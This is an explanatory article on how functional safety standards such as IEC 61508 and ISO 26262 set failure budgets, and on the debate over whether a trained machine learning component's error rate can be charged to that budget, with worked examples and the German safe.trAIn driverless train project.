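# Machine learning error rates in safety integrity level failure budgets

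## How safety standards set and divide a failure budget

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a tank climbs too high, a light curtain that stops a press when a hand reaches in, or the emergency brake assistant in a car. Each of these performs a safety function, meaning it brings a machine or plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. No safety function works every time, so standards give each one a failure budget, which is the total allowed probability or rate of dangerous failure, and designers divide that total among the parts. The calculation is routine for ordinary hardware, but engineers disagree about how to do it when one of the parts is a machine learning (ML) component, such as a neural network that detects people in camera images. Developers measure such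 a component's error rate on test data.

Most of the vocabulary comes from three standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. ISO 26262 is its counterpart for the electronics of road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) presents ISO 21448 as a complement to the other two, which mainly cover malfunctions.

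### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

These standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An analysis team lists the hazardous events that a plant could produce and estimates how often each would happen without the protection under consideration. The team then divides that frequency by the frequency that the company or its regulator will tolerate. The result is the risk reduction factor, which is how many times rarer the protection has to make the event.

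Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, takes a tank in which the pressure exceeds the design limit once every five years, against a tolerable frequency of once in 10,000 years:

(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

A single safety function can provide a risk reduction factor of 2,000 if it fails at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. Two independent protections can provide the same factor together if one fails at most once in every 100 times and the other at most once in every 20, since 100 × 20 = 2,000. A function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when needed. PFD is the reciprocal of the risk reduction factor, so the single function needs a PFD of at most 0.0005.

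IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for low-demand functions, which act less than once a year on average. PFD suits these functions because they are idle most of the time. Functions that act once a year or more are high-demand, and those that run as part of normal operation are in continuous mode. For both, the standard uses a dangerous failure rate per hour (PFH) instead. It divides each scale into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

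| SIL | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that acts once a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 fails about once in 10,000 years, or once in 10⁸ hours, which is the upper limit of SIL 4 in both columns. Lundteigen regards a PFD below 10⁻⁵ as unrealistic. Some industries rule out SIL 4 for the same reason, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

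Reliability engineers calculate with the PFD or PFH. The SIL identifies the band that value falls in and also sets how much rigour designers should put into the architecture, software, tools and procedures.

### The automotive grades

ISO 26262 sets its grades by adding scores rather than dividing one frequency by another, as Schildbach (2018) describes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Analysts score each hazardous event for the severity of the possible injury (S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (exposure, E0 to E4), and how well an average driver could avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3, where C3 is the worst). If no score is zero, they add the three. A sum of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Schildbach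 notes that controllability generally rises to C3 when the car drives itself, because the person inside may be unable to intervene, so automated functions tend to get high grades.

The ASIL then sets targets for the hardware. Texas Instruments (2020), which makes automotive chips, lists them in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours.

| ASIL | Random hardware failures, upper limit | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
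|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ per hour) | at least 99% | at least 90% |
| C | 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ per hour) | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| B | 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ per hour) | at least 90% | at least 60% |

The list starts at ASIL B. Its two percentages concern the design of the circuit. The single-point metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate from faults that cannot, alone and unchecked, violate the safety goal. The latent metric measures how well the design avoids faults that stay hidden until a second fault occurs. Only the failure limit in the first column works as a budget. In Schildbach's example, the maker of a ready-made control unit declares 3 FIT for it, which leaves 7 FIT for the rest of the hardware in an ASIL D function. Infineon, another chipmaker, reproduces the list's figures under headings that describe them as a "possible source" for deriving a target, so they have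 slightly less authority than the SIL bands.

### Dividing a budget of 0.01

Lundteigen's text works through the budget for a second tank. A control valve on the outlet closes by mistake about once a year, and the pressure rises. The tolerable frequency for the accident is once in 1,000 years, so the protection must reduce it by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve provides a factor of 10. The electronic safety function must provide the remaining factor of 100, so it needs a PFD of 0.01. That value is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level, SIL 2.

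The function has three parts in a row. A pressure sensor detects the rise, a logic unit decides to act, and an actuator closes a valve on the inlet. Engineers draw the ways it can fail as a fault tree, a diagram with the loss of the function at the top and the failures of single components at the bottom, joined by logic gates. Here any one of the three failures is enough to lose the function, so the gate is an OR. If the failures are independent,

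PFD = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + p₃

The approximation is good because the probabilities are small. One possible division, with figures chosen for illustration and a full test of every part once a year, looks like this:

| Part | Share of the PFD | Hidden dangerous failure rate that this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.003 | one in about 170 years |
| Logic unit | 0.001 | one in 500 years |
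| Actuator and valve | 0.005 | one in 100 years |
| Unallocated margin | 0.001 | |
| Total | 0.010 | |

The three parts sum to 0.009, and the exact formula gives 0.00898. The last column uses a standard approximation. A failure that nobody notices until the next test stays hidden for half the test interval on average, so a single part with a hidden dangerous failure rate λ and a test interval τ has an average PFD of about λτ/2. A valve that sticks once in 100 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005.

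If field records showed the valve sticking twice as often as that, it would use up the entire 0.01 by itself. Testing it every six months would then bring its share back to 0.005. Lundteigen notes that the extra testing compensates for the higher failure rate but does not make the valve more reliable. The 61508 Association's training workshop *10B SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) works through a similar low-demand calculation from the standard's guidance and adds the effects of imperfect tests and common-cause failures.

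A common-cause failure, in which several channels fail for one shared reason, becomes a concern as soon as a designer duplicates a part. Suppose that two pressure sensors watch the tank, each with a failure probability of 0.003, and either can trigger the shutdown. The function loses its sensing only if both fail, which the tree shows as an AND gate. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply to give about 0.00001. But both sensors may be on the same pipe, where a blockage would disable them together. If one sensor failure in ten has a shared cause, the probability that both fail is about 0.0003, some thirty times the figure for independent sensors. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on the protection of particle accelerators, observes that common-cause failures usually dominate in systems with duplicate hardware.

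For high-demand and continuous functions, designers divide the budget the same way but use failure rates instead of probabilities. Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, tells designers in its manual to add the PFH values along the chain and keep the sum within the limit for the SIL.

### What the sum leaves out

Every entry in that tree represents a random hardware failure, which results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time that follows a probability distribution. Engineers can't predict which of a thousand valves will stick this year, but λ is still usable because maintenance records show roughly how many will.

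A systematic failure has a fixed cause in specification, design or manufacture, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Under the IEC 61508 definition, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or a similar factor can eliminate such a failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, reproduces that definition. It also states that safety engineers once worried mainly about random failures but turned their attention to systematic ones as software took over safety functions.

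Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which ended after 39 seconds. The guidance unit shut down when software reused from Ariane 4 tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large for a 16-bit format. The backup unit had identical hardware and software and had already stopped for the same reason, so the second channel did not help. A failure rate per hour would not have described the fault, because the outcome depended on whether the flight produced a number too large for the format.

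Carrone draws the usual conclusion from cases like this, that adding up random failure rates cannot yield a figure for software reliability, because software does not wear out and all its faults are systematic. Testing could in principle supply a figure, but reaching high confidence would take impracticably long. The standards therefore control systematic failures by prescribing how people develop the system, with more rigour at each higher SIL. In the tables Lundteigen reproduces, documentation of every development step is mandatory at all four levels, but the effectiveness it must reach rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. For new code, the tables make no recommendation on automated checks of error-prone language features at SIL 1 or 2. At SIL 3 and 4 these checks are "highly recommended", and a developer who omits them has to explain why.

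ISO 26262 treats software the same way. Schildbach mentions an exception for components with a long record in the field, which a manufacturer may argue are "proven in use" if their observed incident rate is low enough. For ASIL D, the threshold is 1 FIT, a tenth of the hardware limit. Civil aviation also separates hardware from software. Pai (2025) writes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that numerical safety targets in conventional aircraft systems have applied only to hardware items, while software receives a "development assurance level" that sets the rigour of the process.

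In the tank example, the 0.001 for the logic unit covers its processor, memory and input cards. The program that runs on them adds nothing to the sum. This is a convention based on engineering judgement, and no one takes it to mean that the program is perfect. According to Lundteigen, the stated aim of the prescribed methods is to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the SIL requirement. Carrone says that following the methods does not necessarily achieve the level, and that nobody could prove it if it did.

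### What a machine learning error rate measures

Developers of the ML components covered here mostly use supervised learning. They train a model on many examples labelled with the right answers, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match those answers, and usually freeze it before it goes into service. They test it on examples not used in training.

Suppose the sensor in the worked example is a camera with a trained network that looks for flames, in a plant where a fire breaks out less than once a year. The network detects the flame in 9,970 of 10,000 test images that contain one, so its recall, the share of real cases it detects, is 0.997. The 30 misses are false negatives, which give a miss rate of 0.003. The network may also report flames where there are none, and these errors are false positives. False negatives are the dangerous errors here, because a false alarm only shuts the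 plant down unnecessarily. In a car that brakes by itself, a false alarm can be dangerous too.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that "error" means different things in safety engineering and ML theory. In the ML sense that matters for the budget, an error is a wrong output of the component. A failure is the loss of the safety function. An error does not always cause a failure, since a network that misses a flame in one image may detect it in the next.

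The miss rate describes 10,000 particular images. What a safety engineer needs is the generalisation error, the probability that the trained model is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Pai writes it, for a frozen network f, as a sum over all possible inputs x:

Pr(error) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is the probability that x turns up. Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody can list all the inputs or their correct answers. Tests and theory can only estimate it or put a bound on it. (Delseny and colleagues use "generalisation error" for something narrower, the part of the inaccuracy that comes from having only a finite training set.)

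The first factor in the formula depends on the network and stays fixed once training ends. The second is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations that the system meets, which depends on where the system is used. Suppose that a flame detector misses 0.1% of images when a fire is in clear view and 4% when it is behind steam. If 95% of fires are in clear view and 5% are behind steam, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.04, or about 0.003. If the plant changes its process and 20% of fires now burn behind steam, the miss rate nearly triples to 0.0088, even though the network is the same.

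*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares the SIL table with the performance of leading image classifiers on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Those classifiers left the right label out of their first five guesses about 1% of the time. A sensor that missed one demand in a hundred would use up a 0.01 budget, leaving nothing for the logic and the valve.

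A frozen network's errors have the main features of systematic failures. Pai stresses that the network is deterministic, so an input that produces a wrong answer today will produce the same wrong answer later. The cause lies in the design, and only a design change, such as retraining, removes it. Two copies of the network given the same image will make the same mistake, much as the two Ariane computers did. But these errors also differ from ordinary software bugs, which a programmer can usually trace to a faulty line and correct. The National Academies report that ML perception will never be perfect, partly because of gaps in the training data, human labelling errors, and the methods' tendency to do worse on rare cases. They add that the data serve as the component's specification, which is always incomplete. Some residual error is therefore expected in the finished product, and its developers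 publish a figure for it.

That figure looks much like the failure rate of a valve. Nobody controls the order in which inputs arrive, so over many demands the errors occur at a roughly steady frequency, provided that the operational profile stays the same. But nothing has worn out or broken. On a third reading, the flame detector has not failed in the sense used in the hardware tables, because it works as built but does not perform well enough when steam is present. ISO describes the hardware part of ISO 26262 as not addressing the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when they have no faults. In road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers such shortfalls and sets its own acceptance criteria.

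The flame detector's fault tree allots 0.003 to the sensor, and the network's measured miss rate is also 0.003. If that rate may be entered for the sensor, the function's total is 0.009, which is within its budget. If the network counts as software, the sensor entry covers only failures of the camera and processor, and the designer has to address the network's misses by following a list of development methods. Those methods were written for code that people specify and review line by line, and Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in the function at all. This leaves open whether a trained network's error rate may be entered in the failure budget and, if so, as what.

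## The case for charging machine learning errors to the random-failure budget

Some safety engineers say that a machine learning error rate may be counted in the failure budget alongside random hardware failures. Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe set out this argument in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Braband works at Siemens Mobility, which builds trains and railway signalling, and Schäbe works at TÜV Rheinland, a German company that assesses safety-related equipment.

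### A trained model as a statistical model

Braband and Schäbe start from how analysts set a SIL, which is to treat the control system as a black box and ask what happens when it gives a wrong output. The answer is the same whether the box contains relays, ordinary software or a neural network. A nursing robot that hands out medicine needs a SIL in any case, while an assistance system that a human can always override normally needs none.

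The difference appears when an assessor looks inside the model. On this view, training a network is the same kind of work as fitting a line to points on a graph, only with far more parameters and data. Braband and Schäbe show what can go wrong with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have the same summary statistics to two decimal places, but a straight line describes only the first properly. The second follows a curve, an outlier tilts the line in the third, and a single distant point determines the slope in the fourth. A network can go wrong in the same ways if its designers choose an unsuitable model, overlook outliers or collect data from the wrong situations.

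Even a well-fitted model makes some errors, because its training data are only a sample. A different sample would have produced slightly different parameters, and so a slightly different boundary between "person" and "no person". Decisions that depend on those parameters will therefore be wrong with some probability.

IEC 61508 requires predictable behaviour, which for ordinary equipment means negligible systematic failures and rare random ones. Braband and Schäbe argue that a trained model can be predictable too, but only statistically. They conclude that such a model "will contribute to random dangerous failures" and that designers must give it part of the budget for those failures.

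The 2010 edition of the standard is an obstacle to this argument because it lists artificial intelligence among the techniques it does not recommend at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Lundteigen takes this to exclude AI from the safety function. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly, as covering AI used to correct faults. The entry appears next to one on dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, and both techniques would make a control system unpredictable. In their view, the AI entry does not apply to a network that does the function's ordinary work, because such a network is not reacting to a fault.

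### The two-class example

Braband and Schäbe then show how to calculate the charge. A system measures one quantity, X, to classify an object as "left" or "right". X is normally distributed in each class, with mean m₁ and standard deviation σ₁ for left, and m₂ and σ₂ for right. The system answers "left" if X is at or below a cut-off z, and "right" otherwise.

If the four parameters were known, the two error probabilities would follow at once:

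α = 1 − Φ((z − m₁)/σ₁), the chance of calling a left object "right"

β = Φ((z − m₂)/σ₂), the chance of calling a right object "left"

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the first mistake is the dangerous one, the designer must charge α to the budget, and β only measures how often the system reacts unnecessarily.

In practice the system has to learn the parameters from samples. Using the estimates as if they were exact would understate the risk, so Braband and Schäbe replace each one with a confidence bound on the unfavourable side. For a left sample of n objects with estimated mean m and standard deviation s, the bounds are

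mean: m + t · s/√n

standard deviation: s · √((n − 1)/χ²)

where t and χ² are quantiles of the t and chi-squared distributions for the chosen confidence. (Their printed formulas swap the bounds for the two means, but their text has them the right way round.) Both changes push the left distribution towards the cut-off and so make α larger.

Each bound has a probability γ of being wrong. Two bounds enter the formula for α, so the designer counts α + 2γ against the random-failure budget. Braband and Schäbe note that treating γ as the probability that the true value lies beyond the bound is Bayesian and requires a suitable prior distribution.

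For SIL 1 the PFD must not exceed 0.1. They divide it as follows:

| Item | Share of the PFD |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.05 |
| Algorithm: misclassification, α | 0.025 |
| Algorithm: allowance for wrong bounds, 2γ (γ = 0.0125) | 0.025 |
| Total | 0.100 |

They leave the calculation for SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, as an exercise. To work through it, suppose that the samples give a mean of 0 for left and 4 for right, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and that half the budget again goes to the algorithm in the same proportions.

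| Target | Objects sampled per class | Cut-off z | Right objects called "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100 | 2.56 | 7% |
| SIL 1 | 10,000 | 2.01 | 2% |
| SIL 4 | 100 | 6.13 | 98% |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 | 4.22 | 59% |

At SIL 1, the method produces a usable classifier even from 100 objects per class. At SIL 4, the classifier labels nearly every object "left". More data help, but the two classes overlap so much that even with perfect knowledge of the parameters, the system would misclassify almost half of the "right" objects at SIL 4.

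The SIL 4 rows also depend heavily on the assumption that the normal curve is the true model. With 100 objects, the cut-off lies six standard deviations from the mean of the left class, where nobody has observed anything, so the claimed error probability comes entirely from the formula for the curve. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assume they know the true model, which a designer would have to justify in practice. They also need the samples to represent the environment in which the system will work.

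### The research challenge and the answers to it

Braband and Schäbe therefore end with a research challenge in which the designer lacks this knowledge. The designer receives a set of points in a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and may ask for more points within limits, but is not told how the points arose. The designer may use any classification method, but must state which assumptions would allow a safety argument under a recognised standard such as IEC 61508, and how someone could check them in practice. Braband and Schäbe reason that if nobody can do this for points in a plane, at least some classes of AI algorithm cannot be used for safety.

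Siemens Mobility turned the problem into a student competition in 2021. *AI Dependability Assessment Student’s Challenge*, which contains the rules, describes a game between an assessor and a safety expert. The assessor secretly chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution, draws points from the distribution, and labels those inside the region red and the others green. The safety expert sees only the labelled points and has to make the safety argument. Red stands for a stop signal, so calling a red point green is the dangerous error.

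The target was one dangerous error in 1,000, and the organisers had removed most of the usual difficulties. All the labels were correct, the points were independent, the distribution never changed and a clean boundary separated the colours. None of the 32 entries contained a theoretical argument that met the target. In more than half of them, the classifier did worse on new points than the team had estimated. A few teams met the target in practice, or came very close, but some of them did so by calling so many green points red that trains would have stopped far too often.

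Researchers outside the competition have also worked on the problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) divides the square into 62,500 small cells. It estimates how likely the next point is to land in each cell and assumes that the correct colour does not change within a cell. It then builds an upper bound on the error probability cell by cell. This replaces the normal curves with a weaker assumption, but someone still has to decide how small the cells must be. According to the paper, this size is hard to estimate, and the best one can do is assume the existing data are sufficient for estimating it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the same example and also seeks an upper bound on the probability of misclassifying the next point.

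In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) restate their proposal in terms of the railway standards, which use a "tolerable functional failure rate" for the same purpose as the PFH. They divide the safety case for an ML function into two parts. The first covers the hardware and the program that runs the network, and they expect little trouble there because the program only has to evaluate a fairly simple formula. The second covers the network's decisions, to which they allocate part of the tolerable rate.

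In their 2022 article, Braband and Schäbe also address the main difficulty with their view: a network repeats its errors on the same inputs and probably on similar ones. They accept that such an error could be called systematic. They ask whether an operator may put a system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain data, or whether validation has to be free of errors. They suggest that one will probably have to tolerate some errors, and with them a certain hazard rate, because an error might still turn up later in trials or in operation.

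They add that tests or operating experience can demonstrate the rate only for low levels such as SIL 1. Higher levels need an analytical model of how the data arise, like those engineers already use for errors in data transmission. Such a model is easier to find for sensor data with a known physical structure, and they suggest that methods whose structure is easier to explain than that of neural networks may be easier to approve. The strongest version of the budget view therefore depends on a condition that the competition entrants could not meet even for points in a square.

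### Other ways to put a number on the model

Other engineers have arrived at similar proposals in different ways. In a 2019 presentation to a conference of the German standards body DKE, Henrik Putzer proposed a quantity called λAI, which would be for a trained model what the failure rate λ is for hardware. Braband and Schäbe object in both papers that Putzer did not define it precisely. A definition would have to specify which errors count as failures, which operational profile applies, and how to convert errors per input into failures per hour.

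The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, on the development and trustworthiness of "autonomous/cognitive systems", comes from the same circle of people. Braband and Schäbe describe the DKE's work as centred on the development process and the life cycle. They would rather solve the problem under the existing standards than wait a long time for new ones to be written.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) give a more exact version in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They define generalisation error by the same sum as Pai, state that it is equivalent to the PFD of IEC 61508, and use the two terms interchangeably. In their reading, a PFD of 0.01 means that the network would fail on 1% of an endless series of independently selected demands.

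This approach doesn't assume that the network itself behaves randomly, because the chance lies in which demand comes next. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities are controversial for conventional software, but consider them useful for ML because arguments about its uncertainty are naturally stated as probabilities.

The equation holds only if each input is one demand and each error is a dangerous failure. Zhao and colleagues consider an image classifier for which every camera image is a demand. A person on a railway line appears in hundreds of very similar successive images, so for a real detector the two quantities can differ widely.

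Zhao and colleagues also split the generalisation error into three parts:

- The estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture.
- The approximation error is the gap between that network and the best possible classifier of any kind.
- The Bayes error is what even the best possible classifier gets wrong, for instance because two people would label the same image differently.

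Better training reduces the estimation error, and a better architecture reduces the approximation error. Zhao and colleagues compare the effort to bring both to zero with the effort to write perfect software. No development method removes the Bayes error. If part of the error rate will remain however well the developers work, a list of development methods cannot make it negligible, and the designer has to allow for it somewhere. This argument for the budget view does not depend on the analogy with worn-out hardware.

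Zhao and colleagues combine evidence from development with failure-free operation to show that a network meets its target. They use a form of Bayesian inference that assumes the least favourable prior beliefs consistent with what the assessor knows. The published theorems assume independent demands and a constant operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues list both assumptions as open problems.

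The Japanese proposal borrows its criterion from sensors. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, start from a less favourable reading of the standards than Braband and Schäbe. They believe that the current rules forbid, or come close to forbidding, a design with an explicit probability of missing its safety requirements. So they look to IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019 for sensors that protect people from machinery. A sensor's readings also scatter with the environment, and the specification sets limits on how often they may be dangerously wrong. The condition is

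P > 1 − L/D

where P is the probability that an output is within the safe range, L is the highest PFH that the SIL allows, and D is how often per hour the system calls on the component. The formula says that demands per hour, multiplied by the chance of an unsafe output, must stay below the permitted failures per hour.

For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara use a required P of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, taken from the specification, which corresponds to four demands an hour at the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. In their example, a network estimates the distance to an object, and its errors follow a normal distribution. The safe range must extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side to meet the SIL 3 figure. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the rest of the machine must tolerate an error of 56 centimetres. As in the two-class example, the designer has to assume that the curve keeps its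 shape far beyond the data.

Morikawa and Matsubara compare five ways of making an ML component acceptable and score each for cost and difficulty. The sensor formula ties for the best score with reliance on a long record of use, but the latter rules out retraining the model. They are still cautious about the formula because engineers have little experience with the specification, and each industry would have to discuss whether it suits ML at all.

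### safe.trAIn and the 1% target

The fullest attempt to use such a number in a real design is safe.trAIn, a publicly funded German project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Its partners, including Siemens, research institutes and safety assessors, worked on obstacle detection for driverless regional trains. Driverless metros have run for years on closed lines, but a regional train may meet a person or a fallen tree on the track. The project's engineers saw no way to detect such obstacles reliably without ML.

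*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, explains why the project used a PFD. Analyses showed that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, which makes obstacle detection a low-demand function. Safety experts derived a target of 1% from event trees, which trace how an initial event can lead to different outcomes. Like the 0.01 in the tank example, this target is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the project assigned it to SIL 2.

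The project also compared the system with a train driver. European railway rules allow a company to justify a new system by showing that it is as safe as an existing one. Meller and colleagues put a driver's probability of error at 1%, a figure from A. Hinzen's 1993 work on human error in railways. In *safe.trAIn*, a 2025 conference talk, Marc Zeller of Siemens sums up the aim as "overall as good as driver". He bases the 1% on further analysis and on ATO-Risk, a 2023 study by the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research. Comparisons with human performance are common for ML. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes average human performance as a promising basis for quantitative targets, and cites work on self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

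The project then made the same move as Zhao and colleagues and tied the PFD to a standard ML measure:

PFD = 1 − recall

The PFD is then the miss rate on obstacles, so a system that misses 10 in 1,000 test cases has a PFD of 1%. According to Zeller, the engineers were to measure recall on a set of scenarios and judge hits and misses against the definition of the safety function. A demand here is a whole encounter with an obstacle, which is closer to what IEC 61508 means by the term than a single image would be.

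Counting hits and misses required a precise definition of an obstacle. The German rule requires drivers to watch the line and look out for irregularities that could endanger the train, and leaves the rest to common sense. The project had to specify how large an object the system must detect, at what distance, and in what light. Its engineers divided the space ahead into an observation zone, a warning zone and a danger zone, and only an object in the danger zone triggers an immediate reaction. They left the train operator to list the objects that require a reaction. Changing any of these definitions can alter the measured recall, and therefore the PFD, even if the detector stays the same.

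Recall also ignores false alarms, so a system that braked all the time would have perfect recall. Meller and colleagues address this in the part of the system that combines the detectors, which requires several sensors to agree for some decisions and accepts a single sensor's output for others. False alarms also matter for safety, because *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for such trains. A PFD based on recall does not cover that goal.

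### The safety case and its results

The project did not rest its case on the measured recall alone. Its safety case has five parts, which Zeller calls pillars:

1. **Processes.** Developers follow a process made for perception systems. They work through a list of 22 concerns specific to AI, such as wrong labels in the data, and collect evidence that each is under control.
2. **Redundancy.** The system combines cameras with laser scanners (lidar), and ML detectors with conventional ones, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another.
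3. **Understanding of causes.** Experts in railways and in AI examine whether the system gives the right answer for the right reason. One tool is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the output.
4. **Testing.** Engineers test single components and the whole system on real and simulated data.
5. **Monitoring in operation.** The system watches for inputs unlike those it was trained on.

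Zeller says that the pillars can compensate for each other's weaknesses, and that assessors have to find the balance between them. Only the fourth pillar produces a recall figure. The others give reasons to believe that the figure will hold on the railway, so the approach combines the budget approach with the older practice of prescribing how a system is developed.

Meller and colleagues state that the project aimed to make the procedure clear and did not seek a complete safety case. It developed a prototype and a virtual test field, since test runs on working lines are costly and restricted. It also produced a published specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, for describing the ODD of a train. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the partners wrote an example safety case of limited scope and had it assessed. They found suitable methods for most of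 the 22 concerns, but could not demonstrate that four were under control:

- differences between synthetic and real data
- unreliability in rare or extreme cases
- uncertainty in the model's outputs
- drift in the data after the system enters service

Three of these affect whether PFD can be equated with 1 − recall. Recall measured on simulated scenes applies to the real railway only if the simulation is close enough to it. Rare cases may be missing from the scenarios. With drift, the trains would no longer be meeting the situations on which the engineers had measured recall. The project had a target and a formula for comparing a detector with it, but could not yet show that the formula would give the PFD of a train in service.

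### Disputes over the PFD

In an abstract for the Safety Critical Systems Club's 2025 Munich seminar, *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems*, Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility writes that the use of a PFD as the measure led to controversies in some places. He does not describe the objections, but two parts of the reasoning are open to dispute.

The 1% PFD is tied to an estimate of the demand rate, or how often dangerous obstacles appear, which can vary from line to line. If a train meets one a year, it would miss one in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. On a line where people cross the tracks every month, the same detector would miss one about every eight years, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is worse than SIL 1 allows, and at that frequency IEC 61508 would no longer class the function as low-demand.

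The other is the comparison with a driver. Thomas and Conrad report that published analyses of the safety objectives for such systems partly differ. In 2023, Braband and others arrived at levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, depending on the function. Simply assuming one human error in 1,000 hours would lead to comparatively strict targets. But Thomas and Conrad also cite a 2024 study by Lahneche and others that found drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time. By that count, a driver fails on 70% of demands. The 1% figure describes how often a driver makes a mistake, and the 70% figure how often the train hits the obstacle anyway. A system "as good as a driver" could be held to either figure, and Thomas and Conrad conclude that the comparison needs rethinking.

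Unlike Braband and Schäbe, Zeller and Schnitzer, two of the project's engineers, write that AI brings new sources of systematic failure into a system. Under IEC 61508, systematic failures have no share of the PFD.

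## The case that machine learning errors are systematic and should have no rate

Engineers who reject a failure rate for machine learning argue that a frozen network's errors are systematic failures. A flame detector given the same picture of a fire behind steam a thousand times will miss the fire either every time or never. Developers remove the cause of a miss by changing the data, the labels or the training. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives systematic failure as the reason safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software.

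On this view, the developers should investigate each of the 30 flames that the detector missed in its test set. An engineer who enters the miss rate of 0.003 in the fault tree is allowing for defects that should be removed.

Chance plays a part in training a network. Delseny and colleagues call ML algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", unlike conventional ones. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training twice on the same data can produce two different models. But developers freeze one model before it goes into service, and from then on it is as repeatable as any other program. The argument does not cover a system that keeps learning in use, because its answer to the same input may change over time.

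### The precedent of ordinary software

Engineers had this dispute about conventional software long before ML. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue against failure rates for programs because programs do not corrode or suffer fatigue, and copies of a program do not vary as manufactured parts do. They write that if a mechanical engineer asks for the reliability of a program, the answer is either 1 or 0.

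They mainly dispute the assumption that running a program is like tossing a coin, with the same chance of success each time. They give two counterexamples. One program adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every run and produces a wrong output when the counter returns to zero. It works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. In both cases, the long record without failures would have supported a low failure rate just before the program failed.

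The counter example matters less for a network that processes each image separately, since it stores nothing from earlier images, but the leap-year example applies directly. If engineers test a pedestrian detector only from March to November, they may have no images with snow, and a good record over those months is little evidence of how the detector will perform in January.

Daniels and Tudor also doubt that hours of operation are interchangeable. A million copies of a program that each run for one hour add up to the same total as one copy that runs for a million hours, but the short runs give no evidence that the program will still work in its second hour.

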